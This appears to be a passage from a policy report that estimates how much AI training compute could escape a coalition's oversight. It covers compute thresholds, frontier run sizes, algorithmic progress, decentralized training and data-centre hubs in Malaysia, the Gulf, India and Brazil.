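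The EU's legal threshold is 10^25 operations, and President Biden's revoked order set one of 10^26. At 35 per cent of peak, 200,000 H100s would pass the EU threshold in under two days and the American one in 17. A 100 MW site would take about four days and five weeks respectively. But 760 H100s would need more than 14 months to reach 10^25 and 12 years to reach 10^26. In 90 days they could complete about half the training run of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The US threshold is therefore strict if the worry is a frontier run, but loose by the standard of MIRI's draft treaty, which sets a limit of 10^24 operations that the 760 H100s would pass in about six weeks.

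Two of the assumptions could reasonably be different. Developers can train on 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster, and Denain and Wu used a peak speed about 1.5 times higher for a model trained that way. A run can also last longer than 90 days. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, but better methods will probably appear before a year-long run on a small cluster ends.

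### How large the largest runs are

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, so 1 per cent of the chips sold by the end of 2025 could have matched it in 90 days.

Grok 4 is probably no longer the largest training run. Developers generally don't publish the training compute of their strongest 2026 models, and outside estimates differ several-fold. The highest estimate comes from extending the trend. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would put the largest run in December 2026 near 5 × 10^27 FLOP. That is probably too high, because the extrapolation starts from Grok 4 and xAI's runs were unusually large. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took about seven times as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and both came out in February 2025.

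OpenAI's budget suggests a lower number. The company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and had spent roughly half of that year's compute on research and development. If a tenth of that half went to final training runs, as in 2024, the equivalent of about 87,000 H100s running all year would complete roughly 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI has added many chips since, but it also divides the total among several models. The capacity of individual sites suggests a number in between. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest data centres could sustain about 3 × 10^20 operations per second in training in December 2025, or 2.3 × 10^27 over 90 days.

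A frontier run at the end of 2026 will probably use between 10^27 and 5 × 10^27 FLOP. On the assumptions used for the table, that takes between 370,000 and 1.9 million H100-equivalents for 90 days, or 0.7 to 4 per cent of a world stock of about 50 million. A coalition of the United States and its closest allies would leave perhaps 8 million uncovered, several times what the run needs. A coalition that also included the Gulf, South-East Asia and China would leave about a million. That is within the range a run might need, so the formula alone is not enough to determine whether the gap is large enough.

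Even the sizes of older runs are known only roughly. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which ends in mid-2025, has 33 entries. Epoch rates nine as high-precision and ten as speculative, and gives no figure for eight of the speculative ones. Where a developer disclosed too little, Epoch often inferred training compute from test scores. When tested on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and for DeepSeek-V2 it gave more than four times the true value. An error of a factor of 2.2 in either direction would turn 370,000 chips into 170,000 or 800,000.

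The largest training run does not necessarily produce the strongest model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although it probably used more to develop GPT-5 overall, including experiments. A coalition that watched only for record-sized runs could therefore miss the model it cared about. A watch list set at 10^26 operations would still be short at first, since Epoch AI projects about 30 models above that size by the start of 2027, but more than 200 by 2030.

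### What a developer needs besides the final run

Before the final run, a company runs experiments at various scales to find out which ideas work. It generates synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes for another to learn from. It trains models it never releases, and some jobs fail and have to restart.

Denain and Wu measured how much of three companies' spending on research and development compute went to the final training runs of released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, with only 9.6 per cent going to final runs. MiniMax spent $141 million, with 22.6 per cent going to final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, with 12.3 per cent. The figures for these two Chinese developers come from documents they published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

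On these figures, total development takes roughly four to ten times the compute of the final runs. Egan and Heim had estimated two to four times. If a developer's final run occupied 200,000 uncovered chips for 90 days, the whole programme would occupy them for about 13 months at MiniMax's ratio and more than two and a half years at OpenAI's. The ratios compare spending, not operations, and research tends to leave chips idle more often than a final run does. Spending is still the better measure for a coverage gap, because a rented chip takes up uncovered capacity even when idle.

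A developer that follows the leaders might need much less compute, because published papers, rumours and the behaviour of released models already show what works, so it can skip many experiments. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share, which is close to OpenAI's, does not. Leaving out MiniMax's video models also removes most of its lead, lowering its share to about 12 per cent, a figure Denain and Wu regard as a lower bound. With only three companies and wide error bars, the data cannot show how much compute a follower saves.

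Running the finished model also takes compute. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute the five largest developers used in December 2025 combines research, training and serving users.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
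| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the two companies divide their chips between their AI laboratories and everything else. The totals have since risen. Computing and related infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, and its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

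A gap of 200,000 H100-equivalents is about a third of what the smallest of the five had at the end of 2025. It is also about what OpenAI had in mid-2024, as its fleet grew from 103,000 to 386,000 that year. OpenAI used those chips for both research and a very popular product. A hidden developer with no public product could use nearly all of its chips for training. It would need them later if it wanted to run many copies of the model, but by then a treaty that banned the training would already have failed.

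### The same capability takes less compute each year

Researchers agree that better algorithms and data lower the compute needed for a given capability every year, but they disagree widely on how fast.

Older estimates have the compute needed for a fixed result falling about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three such estimates from separate sources, with halving times of six to eight months. In February 2026 Epoch AI gave a best guess of tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. For each of several test-score levels, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least compute any model had used to reach that level and measured how fast it fell, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about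 60-fold. Its forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. The threefold figures mostly describe the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI included the later stages and measured "catch-up" progress, meaning the fall in compute needed to reach a level that another developer has already reached. Catch-up progress is more relevant to a coverage gap, because a developer hiding in one will usually be behind the leaders. The estimates are less certain, though, because each trend line is based on a handful of models, many with uncertain compute, and developers can tune models to do well on the tests.

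The consequences are large whichever rate is right. Suppose a coalition worries about any model as capable as Grok 4, which took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train in July 2025. The table gives the time until such a model can be trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what 760 H100s can do in 90 days.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time from July 2025 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5 years | Mid-2030 |
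| 10-fold | 2.4 years | End of 2027 |
| 20-fold | 1.8 years | Spring 2027 |
| 60-fold | 1.3 years | Late 2026 |

These dates assume that the rate stays constant while the requirement falls 250-fold, but there is reason to expect a slower rate for a small cluster, because some improvements save more compute in larger runs. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, at one small scale and 26 times less at a scale 30 times larger. A developer confined to 760 chips would gain less from such an improvement than the company that found it.

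It would also struggle to find such ideas itself. According to Epoch AI, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and concluded that the most important ones took a lot of compute to develop and test. So the need for compute falls fastest for a developer that can read what others have found, and would fall more slowly if the leading companies kept their methods secret.

Distillation, in which a weaker model trains on a stronger model's answers, is the most direct way to catch up. The weaker model learns more per word from these answers than from ordinary web text. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the language model it learned from and took about 3 per cent of the compute. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. A compute provider cannot detect this, but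 the company that runs the stronger model can, since its own servers produce the answers. Checks on compute would do little to slow distillation, and limits on who can query a model in bulk might do more.

As training methods improve, a follower needs less compute to reach a fixed level of capability, but this doesn't help it catch up with the leaders, who use the same methods on more chips. If methods improve tenfold a year and the largest runs grow fivefold, the leaders' effective compute grows 50-fold a year. For a treaty or a scheme to detect dangerous models, the fixed level matters, so the amount of uncovered compute that is safe to ignore shrinks every year. Export controls are mainly meant to preserve a lead, so a coverage gap that stays the same size undermines them less over time.

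### Can several smaller sites act as one?

Developers have preferred to keep the chips together because, in the usual method, every group of chips must average its results with the others after each batch of data, and each exchange is about as large as the model. Two lines of research reduce the need to keep chips together, one by building faster connections and the other by exchanging results less often.

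Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from October 2025, modelled a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the size of Grok 4's, spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would be linked by 4,800 kilometres of fibre and use 10 gigawatts for about 100 days. Each batch would take about five seconds to process, and light would cross the network in 24 milliseconds, so distance would add little delay. Most of the delay would come from the amount of data sent. With connections 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, training would take at most 5 per cent longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the price of the buildings.

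Nobody has built anything on that scale, but parts of it exist. Nvidia has tested training a model of 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses, according to Epoch AI. In March 2025, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quoted the analyst Dylan Patel as saying that Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres. Epoch AI still expects companies to choose a single campus where they can get the power, because a network has more points of failure and needs more permits.

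This evidence concerns very large sites with one operator and a private network. The smallest site in the model draws 300 megawatts, three times as much as the site in the worked example. The evidence shows that a holdout with several big data centres under one company could use them as a single site, so counting only the largest would understate what the holdout can do. We can infer little from it about a gap made up of small, unconnected sites.

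The second approach, which Google DeepMind researchers call DiLoCo, suits weaker connections. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, up to 500 in the original experiments, before the sites combine their changes. This cuts data traffic roughly in proportion to the number of steps. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, which makes training less efficient. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute 1.5-fold, according to Epoch AI, and a simple extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives a sixfold loss.

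Newer versions of the method cope better with chip failures and delays. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each of eight groups of chips keeps working when another fails or falls behind. In a simulation of 1.2 million failure-prone chips, the system spent 88 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for the usual method. Models of up to 9 billion parameters scored about as well as models trained the ordinary way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes another test, in which a 12-billion-parameter model was trained across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, also without a loss of quality.

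All of these models are small. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, so the longest run by Douillard and colleagues, which trained 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's total. The failures were also simulated, on a few thousand real chips.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest collaborative training run over the ordinary internet, which produced a model of 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants each supplied at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, earned rewards through a blockchain system, and could join or leave freely. They compressed the data they exchanged more than 146-fold. The model is roughly level with Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as much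 text. It scored 67.1 per cent against Llama's 65.6 on a broad knowledge test, and 80.6 against 84.3 on a test of predicting how everyday situations continue. Differences in the training data make the comparison loose.

By the same approximation, Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is a thousandth of Grok 4's run and about a quarter of what 760 H100s could complete in one building in 90 days. By Epoch AI's estimate, the network behind it was running at about 9 × 10^17 operations per second in December 2025, more than three times the speed of 760 H100s at 35 per cent of peak. At that speed, the network would still complete only about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, little more than a hundredth of Grok 4's run.

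Training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates held, the two would be the same size around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI thinks the techniques for training over the internet could work at frontier scale but doubts that such projects will gather enough chips this decade. Based on comparisons with the volunteer project Folding@home and the hardware behind Bitcoin, it concluded that the training networks of December 2025 could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. The Bitcoin comparison is generous unless training networks can pay participants as well as Bitcoin does.

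Changes in how companies train may matter sooner. More training compute now goes to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. Separate machines can generate these attempts with little communication. Prime Intellect, a start-up, has trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way with more than 800 contributing machines. As this work makes up more of training, a smaller share of training needs one large site.

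South-East Asia's assumed 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 illustrate how much depends on whether training can be spread across many sites. At a single site, they could complete about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. Spread over 80 sites of 5,000 chips, they would lose a factor of about 2.3 if the efficiency figures for eight sites could be extrapolated. That leaves the equivalent of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, close to Grok 4's training compute. If loosely connected training fails at that scale, the limit is what one site of 5,000 chips could complete, about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The two estimates differ by a factor of 35, and no published run is close enough to this scale to show which is right. Both also assume that one customer could rent every chip in the region, which is unrealistic.

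### What would settle the question

Proponents and critics of a small coalition could agree on most of the arithmetic and still reach opposite conclusions, because they have different training runs in mind. Matching the largest run of late 2026 takes at least several hundred thousand chips, plus several times that run's compute for research. Reaching last year's best capabilities takes less compute every month. The designers of a scheme therefore have to decide which capability it is meant to catch, and measurement can't settle that choice.

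Better data would reduce the remaining uncertainty. The European Commission should already hold notifications from developers above 10^25 FLOP, and it could publish the number of runs in each size band without naming models. That would narrow the fivefold range for the frontier. A list of the largest data centres in each holdout, with the operator and any private connections between sites, would show whether the uncovered chips could be used together in one training run.

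The decisive test of training across loosely connected sites is a run of at least 10^25 FLOP that matches single-site training, with the lost efficiency reported. Companies with many data centres have reasons to try this because it would let them use older chips and spare capacity. If the efficiency loss stayed near the 1.5-fold measured for eight sites, total uncovered compute would be the right figure to watch, but if the loss grew sharply with scale, the largest uncovered site would matter more.

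The fall in compute requirements is the easiest part to check. If the compute needed for a given capability has fallen 60-fold per year since July 2025, some model trained with about 2 × 10^24 FLOP should match Grok 4 by now. Researchers can look for one among the open models whose developers disclose their training compute. They would also need to check whether it was trained on a stronger model's answers, since a developer without access to those answers might need far more chips.

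## Where compute could move: Malaysia, the Gulf and smaller hubs

A frontier training run in late 2026 takes at least 370,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, and probably no site outside the United States and China has that many today. How long that remains true depends on how quickly compute could move out of a coalition's territory. A customer can rent from a provider elsewhere within days, and chips can cross a border in weeks, but a new data centre takes about two years.

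### Renting, shipping and building

Customers can start using rented chips abroad quickly because they only need to move their code and training data, either over a network or by hand. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). A petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would take about nine days to send over a line of 10 gigabits per second, but it fits in a suitcase. The finished model is far smaller, and the customer can bring it back on one drive.

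The provider must have chips free, and a customer who wants thousands of them usually has to negotiate. In the weeks before the US rule of November 2026, customers tried to get ahead of it. Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese AI companies had contacted data-centre operators abroad about reserving capacity, and that one large Chinese cloud provider had discussed doing so internally. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) points out that the story relies on three unnamed people. The Reuters story describes enquiries, not signed contracts, so it shows that customers start looking within days but not how soon they get the chips.

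Moving the chips takes longer, mostly because of the time needed to get them running after they arrive. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, a well-funded project in a new building, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and had about 100,000 GB200 chips running by December, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

Chips also need a building with enough power and cooling. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, expect the United States to have 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds at the end of 2026, China more than 24, and the rest of the world about 31, or 28 per cent of the total. Countries outside the United States and China hold only about 18 per cent of AI compute by the customs-based estimate, so a lot of their data centres don't hold AI chips. Many of those are full of ordinary servers or could not cool racks of AI chips,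 but some have empty halls.

The best evidence of empty space comes from vacancy rates in co-location, where tenants install their own servers in somebody else's data centre. TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* gives rates of 0.7 per cent in Johor, 4.9 in Singapore, 20.5 in Jakarta and 23.3 in Bangkok. A company looking to house chips could probably find room in Jakarta or Bangkok much sooner than in Johor. Since November it has also needed a US licence to send the most advanced chips to any of these four places.

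Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the time until a new data centre's first chips are running ranges from 22 months in the United Arab Emirates to 42 in Germany, so the two-year figure does not hold everywhere. They allow another year for a 100-megawatt site to fill up. Their estimates exclude the search for land and the early permits, since companies rarely publish information about these steps.

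Some builders are much faster. OpenAI had power for the first phase at Abilene in 13 months. In Johor, build times have fallen to 9 to 11 months because builders use more prefabricated parts, according to the property consultancy Knight Frank, cited in w.media's *Johor data centers 99% taken up*. That range probably covers only construction on land that already has permits and power. Colt, a US operator, opened a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

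If a coalition were announced tomorrow, some data centers outside it would already be half built. A developer could take over one of these in months, so the two-year figure applies only to sites where construction has not started.

### Why builders choose one country over another

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the costs and revenue of the same 100-megawatt AI data centre over twelve years in ten countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Australia, India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The model assumes that the owner fills the site with Nvidia GB200 chips, keeps them busy 70 per cent of the time and replaces them every four years. It also assumes that the owner rents them out at about $10 per chip-hour at first, and for less as newer chips appear.

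The model discounts future earnings by about 6 per cent a year. It also adds a value for the business after year twelve, equal to eight times its average yearly earnings and discounted in the same way. The US site comes out at roughly $10 billion. The paper then changes one condition at a time. The last line of this table is an added estimate, because the model has no entry for customer checks.

| Change to a 100 MW data centre in the United States | Loss of life-cycle value |
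|---|---|
| Opens a year late | $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Loses typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opens three months late | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| Spends $5 million a year on customer checks (added estimate) | $42 million |

Delay costs so much because chips are by far the largest expense and cost about the same everywhere. IT equipment accounts for about 80 per cent of the capital cost, so cheap land and labour save little. A builder gains most by starting to earn revenue from the chips sooner.

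The country ranking is therefore fragile. The Emirates lead the second-placed United States by about 3.5 per cent of life-cycle value. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. If India could build a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second.

These rankings are less reliable than the broad finding about time. The analysis reports moderate to high confidence in its US timeline and less in the others, some of which are based on a few projects. It also leaves out Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

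### Could customer checks move a project?

The $5 million a year for checks in the table is a generous guess for one site with a handful of very large customers. It would pay for about twenty investigators and lawyers, plus outside reports on who owns the customers. Over twelve years, discounted at the model's rate of 6 per cent, it comes to about $42 million, or 0.4 per cent of the site's value. The builder would lose about the same amount by opening four weeks late. A builder who moved to a country without checks but waited a year longer for power would lose 13 times what the checks cost.

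Checks that left chips idle would cost much more than the paperwork. A 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, so one idle week costs about as much as twelve years of paperwork. A provider can avoid most of that loss by checking the next customer before the last one leaves. But a government that took months to approve each large customer would give builders a real reason to build elsewhere.

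Lost customers matter most. In the model, 5 per cent more revenue raises the value of the site by about 8.5 per cent. If losses work the same way, losing 2 per cent of revenue would cancel the Emirates' advantage over the United States. When chips are scarce, as they were in early 2026, other customers quickly replace those who leave, but a site that depends on tenants who cannot pass the checks is more exposed to losing revenue.

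The model can't capture this difference because it assumes that a data centre earns the same revenue in every country. That is roughly right for a builder whose tenants are American software companies. But a Chinese tenant barred from buying the best chips at home will pay to use them in Johor, and can't use a Texas site that turns it away. Checks that only identify customers would therefore rarely move a project, except perhaps between two neighbouring sites with the same access to power. Checks tied to export licences could redirect the part of the market that serves Chinese companies.

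### Malaysia

Almost all of Malaysia's data-centre growth has been in Johor, which had almost no capacity in 2020 and about 80 per cent of the country's operating capacity in 2024. According to AMRO, more than half of Johor's data centres are larger than 100 megawatts, while those around Kuala Lumpur are mostly smaller than 10 megawatts.

Estimates of Johor's data centre capacity differ several-fold, depending on what they include. The property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield counted 1,110 megawatts in operation in the first half of 2026, 602 under construction and 2,486 in planning (Yaacob, *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction*, 2026). In April, JLL counted 850 megawatts completed and 1,800 under construction (Ong, *Malaysia's data centre capacity to double to 2,055MW by 2026*, 2026). Knight Frank put capacity still to come at 8,542 megawatts (EdgeProp, *Johor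 leads Asia-Pacific data centre pipeline*, 2026), nearly three times Cushman & Wakefield's total for construction and planning.

Mustaffa reports that Malaysia's 117 approved data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, but only 55 were operating in November (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*). The energy ministry expects national demand to reach 22,500 megawatts in 2027, with data centres using 11 per cent of the country's power (The Straits Times, 2026, *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*). That would be about 2,500 megawatts, roughly a tenth of what the approved projects could draw.

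Electricity use is a useful check on announcements because it reflects data centres that are running. AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026) reports that data centres used a record 9.3 per cent of Malaysia's power in the second week of August 2026. Hot weather raised the share, but it is consistent with the ministry's figure of 11 per cent for next year.

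JLL's forecast for Malaysia looks optimistic. The firm expects working capacity to double from 1,025 megawatts at the end of 2025 to about 2,100 at the end of 2026, according to NewPages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026* (2026). Cushman & Wakefield's count for Johor implies about 1,400 megawatts nationally by mid-2026, if Johor still had 80 per cent of the total. To reach JLL's figure, another 700 megawatts would have to open in six months, more than the 602 that Cushman & Wakefield found under construction in Johor.

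Electricity supply will probably limit data centre growth in Johor more than land or demand. The research firm BMI expects the state's new data centres to need about 30 terawatt-hours a year by 2031, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026). That is an average of about 3.4 gigawatts, and more than 90 per cent of the extra electricity that power stations on the Malay Peninsula are likely to generate by then. Large grid upgrades take five to ten years, and Malaysia now requires operators to show that they have their own power and water before they connect. New data centres in Johor could therefore take much longer to open than earlier ones, even if they are built quickly.

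Johor's 1,110 megawatts of data-centre capacity could hold about a million H100-equivalents of AI chips, at the 900 per megawatt that OpenAI's data centres averaged. That is as many as all of South-East Asia would have at the end of 2026 if its share were the assumed 2 per cent. The real number in Johor is lower because its data centres also do ordinary computing.

At that ratio, the smallest plausible frontier run of late 2026 needs about 410 megawatts and the largest about 2,100. Newer chips do more work per unit of power. Abilene's GB200s provide roughly 1,250 H100-equivalents per megawatt, which would lower the range to 300 to 1,500 megawatts. A single 100-megawatt site in Johor is far too small. Three or four neighbouring sites could reach the bottom of the range if fast private fibre connected them and one customer rented them all. But Johor is nearly full, so that customer would have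 to displace existing tenants or wait for new buildings.

Who owns Malaysia's data centres will affect coverage as much as how large they are. Bridge Data Centres and DayOne manage 58 per cent of Johor's built capacity and 41 per cent of what is under construction. Knight Frank says both build quickly with Chinese suppliers to meet demand from Chinese customers. *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows* (Lee, 2026) reports a forecast by the research arm of DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade paper, that Microsoft and Google will supply most of the next wave of AI capacity. If that happens, a US law that reached American companies abroad would cover a growing share of Malaysia's computing capacity even if the Malaysian government never joined a coalition.

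### The Gulf

The largest announced sites outside the United States and China are in the Gulf. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists a 5-gigawatt project in the United Arab Emirates and three in Saudi Arabia that total 3.5 gigawatts. Any of the four would be large enough for a frontier training run if completed. The Emirati site alone could hold about 4.5 million H100-equivalents at the 2025 ratio of compute to power.

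Much less of this capacity is operating. OpenAI and its partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts of their Stargate site in Abu Dhabi in 2026. That phase would hold 180,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents, enough to match the compute used to train Grok 4 in about 90 days but too few for the largest training runs of late 2026.

War has made the Gulf's schedule less certain. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, and its military has threatened the Stargate site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled two outcomes. In the milder one, projects open six months late, construction costs excluding IT equipment rise 10 per cent, and war insurance costs 0.5 per cent of the capital cost each year. The Emirates would then fall from 3.5 per cent ahead of the United States to 1.7 per cent behind. In the worse one, with a year's delay and double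 the extra costs, they would be 7.8 per cent behind and sixth of the ten countries.

Even the harsher case may be too mild. It assumes only 1 per cent of the capital cost a year, but the paper quotes one estimate that put war insurance at 5 per cent of the sum insured after the fighting began, nineteen times the earlier price. But an owner might not insure the whole site, and the price may have fallen since.

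Epoch AI judged in April that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the global build-out but could slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Electricity is less of a constraint in the Gulf than in Johor. The 8.5 gigawatts of announced projects, running all year, would use about 74 terawatt-hours, or 9 per cent of what the Gulf countries generated in 2023. Some analysts doubt that the region's grids can supply data centres without interruption.

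A customer that moved to the Gulf would also escape less scrutiny than one might expect from the size of the sites there, because the chips come from American companies and the United States attaches conditions to their export.

### India, Brazil and the smaller Asian hubs

India has announced three projects, one of 3 gigawatts and two of 1 gigawatt each. It has been slow to build, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an Indian project that waits for a grid connection takes 39 months. They estimate that India's new tax holiday is worth more than $500 million to an eligible 100-megawatt site, which roughly offsets one year of delay. The November rule added no licence requirement for India, so a company faces fewer obstacles sending chips there than to Malaysia.

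Brazil's two announced projects, of 1.5 and 1 gigawatts, would together exceed the capacity of all data centres in Latin America today, which Everlyn and colleagues estimate at about 2 gigawatts. Either project, if finished, could host a frontier training run. But because the plans are so large relative to the region's existing industry, the announcements are weak evidence of what will exist in 2028.

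Indonesia and Thailand have few large sites, but a fifth or more of the co-location capacity in Jakarta and Bangkok is vacant, so they could take small clusters soon. A training run of 10^25 operations, the size that triggers notification under the EU's AI Act, needs about 3,700 H100s running for 90 days at 35 per cent of peak speed. They would draw about four megawatts, which every hub described here could supply.

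Singapore has 1,118 megawatts of working capacity, as much as Johor. It has little room to grow, and much of its overflow has gone to Johor.

The table separates operating, unfinished and announced capacity. The megawatt figures for Johor and Singapore include ordinary data centres. "Unclear" means that most of the public record consists of announcements.

| Hub | Working | Under construction | Planned or announced | Could one site hold a late-2026 frontier run? |
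|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johor, Malaysia | 850–1,110 MW | 602–1,800 MW | 2,486 MW, or up to 8,542 MW including sites under construction | Not today; perhaps several linked sites |
| United Arab Emirates | Unclear | First 200 MW of Stargate UAE, due in 2026 | 5 GW | Yes, if the later phases open |
| Saudi Arabia | Unclear | Unclear | 3.5 GW in three projects | Yes, if built |
| India | Unclear | Unclear | 5 GW in three projects | Yes, if built |
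| Brazil | Under 2 GW | Unclear | 2.5 GW in two projects | Yes, if built |
| Singapore | 1,118 MW | Unclear | Unclear | Unlikely |
| Indonesia and Thailand | Unclear; many vacant halls | Unclear | Unclear | No sign of one |

Coalition members are not obviously better placed than these hubs. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

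Europe 2031 forecasts that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will hold about 11 per cent of the world's AI compute by the end of the decade, measured by the power it draws. On its forecast of roughly 370 gigawatts worldwide in 2031, that share would be about 41 gigawatts, more than the whole world had at the start of 2026. The forecast assumes no customer checks. Some of the 41 gigawatts would be in Canada, South Korea and other likely coalition members, but ordinary growth would still give the uncovered hubs room for many frontier training runs, even if the checks drove no customers to them.

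### What Chinese companies already rent abroad

Chinese companies, which cannot freely buy the best chips at home, provide the clearest evidence that customers will move. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, arranged to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a cloud provider that Nvidia had cleared as a partner. The equipment is worth more than $2.5 billion, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*. At about 2.5 H100s per B200, the chips are equivalent to roughly 90,000 H100s. If all of them were at one site, they could complete about 2.4 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, a little under half the total for Grok 4's training run. ByteDance broke no rule, because the chips never entered China.

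The New York Times reported that a firm called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian group YTL. Speedmatrix is a subsidiary of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. The landlord, operator and customer came from three countries, and the chips from a fourth. A know-your-customer law that applied only to the building's owner would have required YTL to identify Speedmatrix, but YTL might never have had to identify Alibaba. The United States put Megaspeed and Speedmatrix on its Entity List in late November, and Malaysia advised data centres not to host or serve them.

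Providers from likely coalition members also lease computing power to Chinese customers. Nscale, a British company, has about $3 billion of such deals with firms including ByteDance and Tencent, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). Tencent is to use 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia through Nscale. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, they match about 15,000 H100s, enough to pass the EU's threshold in just over three weeks. At $1.50 to $3.00 per hour for an H100, $3 billion would rent between 38,000 and 76,000 H100s for three years, though the length of the leases is not public. If Britain joined a coalition and made its companies check customers abroad, its rules would cover the Indonesian site without Indonesia's consent.

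The total is harder to establish. Chinese companies could get as much as a quarter of their computing power from Nvidia chips in other countries, mostly Malaysia, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026). China had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. If those supplied the other three-quarters, the rented quarter would be nearly 570,000 H100-equivalents. Under the assumed 2 per cent share, all of South-East Asia had only 400,000 at that date. Either the region hosts more than 2 per cent, or the Journal's upper figure of a quarter is well above the usual figure. Finding out which would require customs records and company filings.

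Not all of this compute trains models. ByteDance has very many users outside China and needs chips near some of them, and a rented cluster can run finished models just as well as train new ones. These customers also went abroad because of chip export controls, not customer checks. Their behaviour shows that large companies can rent tens of thousands of chips abroad and that providers will serve them, but not how many others would do the same merely to avoid giving their owners' names. A company with nothing to hide would have to weigh the move against slower contracts, less reliable providers and the attention it would attract.

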